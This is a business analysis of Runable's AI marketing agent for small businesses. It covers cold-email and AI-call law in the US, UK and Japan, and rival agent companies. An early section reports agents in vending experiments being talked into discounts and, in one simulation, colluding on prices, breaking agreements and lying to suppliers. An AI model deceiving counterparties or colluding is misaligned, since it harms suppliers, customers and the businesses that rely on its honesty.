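In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and the shop began to make money. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder, but Seymour Cash still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped more, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agents also remained naive about the law. They were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed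 out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958.

Andon Labs had installed seven such machines in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It has since given agents larger jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at the company's San Francisco shop, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has kept these obligations itself even though it wants to see how much an agent can do alone.

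Andon Labs also runs a simulation, which is easier to repeat. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model manages a vending machine for a simulated year while dealing with daily fees, late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Its score is the average result of five runs.

In a competitive version of the vending simulation, reported in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). An agreement between competitors on a minimum price is illegal in the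 United States even if nobody keeps to it.

These models did much better at business than the first Claudius, so its losses are a poor guide to what an agent would do with the cleaning firm's money now. A campaign with a fixed budget is also simpler than running a shop, because the agent doesn't hold stock or pay suppliers. If the limit is enforced, the advertising can't cost more than $1,000.

But a budget doesn't limit what the agent says. If a stranger replies to a cold email and asks for half price, an agent as easily persuaded as Claudius might agree, and the owners could lose money on every clean. The lies in the simulation are perhaps more worrying, because they came from the model that made the most money. An agent told to get bookings might claim that the cleaners are insured or the best rated in town, and the claim could win bookings until someone checked it. Anthropic's employees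 enjoyed tricking Claudius, and the simulation rewarded only money, so such failures were probably more common in both tests than they would be in an ordinary campaign. Neither test included advertising or measured how often an agent breaks the rules on contacting strangers.

### The law on cold email and automated calls

SiliconANGLE and Pulse 2.0 name the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil among Runable's markets. The first three treat the same message quite differently:

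| Country | Marketing email to a consumer | Marketing email to a company | Marketing call with an artificial voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed until the person opts out | Allowed until the recipient opts out | Needs prior consent for mobile and home phones |
| United Kingdom | Needs consent, with an exception for existing customers | Allowed without consent | Needs prior consent, even from companies |
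| Japan | Needs consent, with an exception for existing customers | Allowed if the company publishes its address without refusing advertising | No general requirement for prior consent |

American law is lenient on email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business email strangers if the sender's name and subject line are honest, the message is recognizable as advertising, and it includes a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out request. An agent can follow these rules easily if everything it uses to send email shares one list of people who have opted out. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per email in 2025. An agent that builds prospect lists can make a violation more serious if it automatically collects addresses from websites that promise not to share them.

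Phone calls are much riskier. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. Under the FCC's rules, a business needs a person's prior written consent to make such a marketing call to their mobile or home phone. The call must also identify the business and offer an automatic way to opt out.

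People who receive these calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. If the agent makes 200 such calls without consent, the cleaning firm could owe $100,000 to $300,000, compared with its advertising budget of $1,000. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. Some courts may therefore be less strict about written consent, but a small firm would be unwise to risk a lawsuit by relying on that.

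Calls to customers are easier to justify. Someone who enters a phone number in the booking form has generally agreed to a call about that booking, so the agent can call to confirm Tuesday's cleaning. It would need separate written consent to call the same person to sell a spring clean. A checkbox on the form can provide that consent, as long as customers can book without ticking it. Runable's agent builds the form, so it could add the checkbox and keep a record of the consent.

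In Britain, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003 set different rules for marketing emails depending on the type of recipient. The cleaning firm can email a limited company that rents an office, but a self-employed accountant next door counts as an individual and must consent first. An agent working from a list of local businesses would have to tell them apart. The regulator also applies the email rules to direct messages on social media. Recipients at companies can still object under data protection law if the email uses their personal details.

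The British rules on automated calls cover equipment that dials a series of numbers and plays sounds "which are not live speech". The most natural reading includes an AI voice, even one that answers questions. A law passed in 2025 raised the maximum fine for breaking the marketing rules from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A two-person firm wouldn't be fined that much, but a platform that places calls for thousands of firms is at greater risk of a large fine.

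Japan has required consent for most advertising email since 2008. The exceptions include people who have handed over a business card and businesses that publish their email address, unless they state next to it that they don't want advertising. The agent would have to check for that notice and respect it. The law on commercial transactions requires firms that phone consumers to sell them something to explain the purpose at the start and not to call again after a refusal. The caller must also give the name of the person making the pitch, and it isn't obvious what name an artificial voice should give.

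Owners can't avoid these rules by leaving the work to Runable. CAN-SPAM can apply to both the business whose service an email promotes and the company that sends it. The British rules cover anyone who sends or instigates a marketing message, and Japan's email law can apply to both the advertiser and a contractor that sends the messages. Runable's terms could require customers to repay its fines or legal costs, but a contract between them doesn't bind regulators or recipients.

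For calls in the United States, Runable's own liability may depend on how much the agent decides. In 2015 the FCC considered apps that texted invitations to their users' contacts. It treated TextMe's users as the senders because they chose the recipients and pressed the button to send, but it treated Glide itself as the sender because the app texted contacts with little control by the user. If the cleaning firm's owners write the script and choose the numbers, Runable looks more like TextMe. If they ask for more customers and the agent does the rest, as Runable advertises, Runable looks more like Glide.

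## Through December 2026: competition for the same small businesses

Owners who don't want to trust Runable with a payment card can choose from plenty of other agents. AIFind's *Best AI Agents for Small Business Work* (2026) lists Runable alongside four of them. Viktor works inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, Parallel AI covers sales, marketing and support, Gojiberry AI looks for likely buyers and contacts them, and CustomGPT.ai answers questions from a company's own documents.

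Runable is cheaper than at least two of these, though its low price is partly a subsidy. Its Pro plan cost $20 a month in August, while Viktor starts at $50, according to Findstack, and AIFind lists Parallel AI subscriptions at $99 and $297.

### Manus and Genspark

Kumar reportedly sees Manus and Genspark as direct rivals. Both sell general agents that do research, analyse data and prepare documents, and both are far larger than Runable. Manus reached $100 million in ARR within eight months of its March 2025 launch, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). That is 50 times Runable's March figure.

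Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and on 27 April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the deal. By June, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July Tencent was negotiating for the largest stake, as Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*.

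On 8 October Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced it had raised more than $500 million, about 24 times Runable's round. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as co-leads and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as existing investors that also took part (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). Manus is therefore independent of Meta again, with Tencent among its owners, but it is unclear whether Tencent got the largest stake.

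Genspark, based in Palo Alto, grew faster than Runable at the same stage. It said it reached $36 million in ARR within 45 days of launching its agent in April 2025, according to The Information, while Runable reported $2 million after three weeks. Sacra's *Genspark* estimates that annualized revenue rose from $85 million at the end of 2025 to $250 million in March 2026. However, Sacra also estimates 100,000 paying seats at $30 a month, which would bring in only $36 million a year. The seat count may be out of date, or many customers may be on other plans, so the $250 million is best treated as a rough outside estimate.

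The table compares valuations with the nearest available revenue figures.

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runable | $65 million (August 2026) | $2 million (March 2026) | 32.5 |
| Manus | about $4 billion, reported target (September 2026) | $100 million (December 2025) | 40 |
| Genspark | about $1 billion (November 2025) | $85 million (end of 2025) | 12 |

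Manus didn't disclose the valuation at which it finally raised the money, and its revenue figure was about nine months old by then. Even so, Runable's investors don't seem to have paid an unusual multiple for an agent company. Genspark's investors paid a much lower multiple, and Genspark's revenue then roughly tripled in three months, if Sacra is right.

Both rivals are also expanding into work outside the chat window. Genspark's agent can phone a restaurant or a dentist for its user. Manus now offers Cue, an app that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets and limits spending to a budget the user sets. This limit is a clearer spending control than any Runable has documented. But Runable still offers the cleaning firm advertising campaigns, which Genspark apparently doesn't, since Sacra's description of Genspark doesn't include them.

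### Emergent and Durable

Of the companies whose agents build software, Emergent probably targets the customers most like Runable's. Emergent (2026) announced on 17 July that it had raised $130 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, five times its valuation four months earlier. It operates from San Francisco and Bengaluru, and its agents build online shops, mobile apps and internal tools. The chief executive, Mukund Jha, says the company made its product for "the non-technical entrepreneur and the small business owner" and that 70% of users had never written code. Lovable, a Swedish company, also lets people build apps by describing them.

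If the $1.5 billion valuation includes the new money, and all of that money bought new shares, Emergent sold less than 9% of the company. Runable sold about 32% to raise less than a sixth as much. But Emergent gives no revenue figure, and many of the 12 million applications it says users have built may be abandoned experiments.

Emergent's list of backers includes "Together", presumably the same Together Fund that backs Runable. Venture funds usually avoid backing two direct competitors, so Together Fund may see the companies as selling different things. It could also profit from Emergent if Runable is wrong about which part of the market will make money.

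Durable is a more obvious choice for a cleaning firm. It builds a small business's website, keeps its customer records and has agents for search optimization, content and operations. Mobrief's *360 billion tokens, 3 million customers, 6 engineers* (2026) summarizes an April post about Durable by its hosting provider, Vercel. The post is partly an advertisement, but its figures are useful because they include token use.

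Durable's AI features and agents use about 1.1 billion tokens a day for 3 million customers, or roughly 370 per customer. Runable's 1.7 million registered users consumed more than a trillion tokens in 90 days, according to Blanco, or at least 6,500 per user per day, about 18 times Durable's figure. Durable's agents may do less, and either company's count may include people who left long ago. But most cleaning firms need only a working site and an occasional change, and a company that can provide those with few tokens has much less to subsidize.

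Runable's small team is not a special advantage either. Durable had six engineers in April, and Genspark had 24 employees when it reported its $36 million.

### Replit's Growth Skills

On 28 August 2026, two days after Runable announced its funding, Replit released Growth Skills, a catalogue of marketing routines that its agent can run to find an app's first customers. Replit calls each routine a "motion", sales jargon for a repeatable way of winning business. The user picks a motion, and the agent runs it for an app.

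One of Replit's three examples launches a cold email campaign through Apollo, which sells business contact details and tools for emailing those contacts. Another, Pixel and Web Intent, judging by its name, puts tracking code on a site to identify visitors who may be ready to buy. The third assesses whether an app could spread among consumers and uses SideShift, which connects companies with social media creators.

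Replit also lists Clay for researching prospects, Stripe for payments, RevenueCat for app subscriptions and PostHog for statistics on product use. In principle, the agent could follow a customer from the first email to the payment. Replit doesn't say in its release note how much of this is automatic, what the partners charge or whether anyone has found customers this way.

If the cleaning firm had built its site on Replit and wanted to clean offices, the email routine might suit it well. Apollo could supply the names of local office managers, and the agent could write to them about the services and prices on the site. The routine would be much less useful for finding households, because a database of business contacts won't show who needs a cleaner at home. The catalogue as a whole seems better suited to a new software company than to a local service, and none of the three examples involves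 buying advertising.

Growth Skills still weaken Runable's claim to be different. "Software creation got automated. Everything after it didn't," Kumar said in SiliconANGLE. Replit can't have put its catalogue together in two days, so it was presumably working on the same problem before Runable's announcement. Base44 was also adding Google advertising to its app builder. A marketing skill is mostly written instructions and connections to other companies' services, so a company that already has an agent can add one fairly cheaply.

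Startups without a large app builder have had the same idea. Revnu runs email, search and advertising campaigns for people who have already built a product. Its founders write in Y Combinator's *Revnu* that "the only moat left is distribution". Crevio, which paid for a place on Findstack's Runable page, promises to build a small business's website and find customers for the business.

Runable may still be easier to use, since it offers campaigns on five advertising platforms without requiring the customer to open an account. That matters to a cleaner who has never heard of Apollo. But customers who have their own Apollo account can presumably keep their contacts if they leave Replit. Runable's advantage is mostly convenience, which competitors with more money can also improve.

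### Suppliers that want the same customers

Runable depends on companies that could do much of its work themselves, including the four that supply its language models. Hazra's list of its image and video models includes Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, and Seedance 1.5 Pro from ByteDance, which created TikTok.

A supplier can undercut its own customer. Suppose a laboratory charges Runable $10 for the tokens needed to build a booking site, but producing them costs the laboratory $4. The laboratory could sell the site through its own agent for $8 and make $4, while Runable would lose $2 at that price.

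Runable has some protection because the laboratories compete with one another. If one raises prices, Runable can move work to another. Genspark also depends on outside models, which Sacra counts among its main risks, but the nine models Genspark uses include one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A laboratory would also lose revenue if it drove away companies that resell its models.

The greater danger is that owners will find an ordinary AI subscription good enough. Findstack argues for Runable over ChatGPT or Claude because Runable publishes a live site, while they describe how to build one. That difference is unlikely to last. OpenAI has hired the creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to lead its work on personal agents, according to China Money Network. Advertisers can already create Meta campaigns from ChatGPT or Claude, so an owner with either subscription may not need Runable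 for that.

Some competitors can include their agents in other products at no extra charge. Sacra reports that Google includes Gemini in a business plan costing $14 per user per month. A cleaning firm that already pays for that plan to get email has Gemini at no extra cost, so Runable has to be worth another $20. Salesforce has made its Agentforce Coworker free in two of its packages, according to AdValorem's *Free AI Industry Reports*. AdValorem also reports that OpenAI launched OpenWorks, a free programme that helps people use AI, on 24 November. It probably competes more with Runable Academy than with Runable's agent.

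Runable can't switch advertising platforms the way it can switch models, because only Meta sells ads on Instagram. If Meta kept its best data for its own assistant or charged outside agents for access, Runable would have to accept the terms or stop running ads there. So far Meta has opened its system to outside agents, presumably because easier buying brings in more advertisers. But Meta and Google can afford to automate campaigns for free because they make their money from the ads, while Runable has to charge for the work.

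Google has the strongest position of these companies. It supplies Runable's models, sells ads to Runable's customers, automates the buying of those ads, and has invested in Emergent through its AI Futures Fund.

### One service that knows the business

Runable's reply is that owners want one service that remembers their business from one task to the next. James Clift, Durable's founder, describes running a small business as "death by a thousand tools, logins, workflows, and designs". A commenter on Runable's Product Hunt launch page wrote that the biggest gap in AI agents is that every session starts from scratch. Both sell products that address the problem, as Runable does, but the problem is real, and most people who have explained the same business to several chatbots would recognize it.

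Shared context could make the advertising better. If the cleaning firm has no free Saturdays for a month, an agent that can read the bookings database could stop paying for ads on searches for a weekend cleaner. Google's automation wouldn't have the booking information unless somebody supplied it, and might go on buying clicks from people the firm would have to turn away.

The database gives customers a much better reason to stay than the saved notes that Runable calls memory. Moving a bookings database is harder than copying a note into ChatGPT, which an owner could do in a minute. But Replit, Emergent and Durable can offer the same advantage to the businesses whose sites or apps they host.

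Other companies hold much of the information an agent needs. The cleaning firm's email may be with Google, its payments with Stripe and its cash with a bank. In November the small-business banking company Novo launched an agent that answers questions about a customer's cash flow and prepares tasks for approval, according to AdValorem. Runable can connect to many outside accounts, but so can its rivals, and each can claim to be the natural place to bring a business's information together.

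Keeping everything in one place also has a risk. When Manus announced its separation from Meta on 11 August, it warned that some users might lose data they had created with its agent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). An unusual regulatory order caused the separation, but a young company can also run out of money or change its product. Findstack sensibly advises against relying on Runable alone for anything an owner couldn't rebuild.

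Runable could test its argument with its own records. If shared context matters, customers who use the agent for both their site and their marketing should get better results and stay longer than those who use separate services. Retention is easier to measure than results, although the keenest customers might stay longer anyway. Runable hasn't published either comparison.

### Runable since the round

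There is no sign of a new revenue figure, major product release or published customer result from Runable between September and early December 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, the company has not yet delivered the planned deeper measurement, extra marketing channels or repairs that the agent starts by itself. Three months is a short time for a team of 15, and Runable may have released smaller changes without announcing them.

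Its rivals have been more visible. Manus released version 2.0 on 28 September, according to TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*, ten days before it announced its funding.

Independent evidence from users is almost as scarce. When Findstack updated its Runable page on 19 November, the page still had no user reviews and listed prices checked in August. The lack of reviews would be surprising for a product with 1.5 million active customers, but it is weak evidence against Runable, because even Crevio, which pays to appear on Findstack, has only one. Findstack itself considers Runable a good-value generalist, but its review doesn't describe giving the agent any task, and it may earn a commission when readers visit a vendor through its links.
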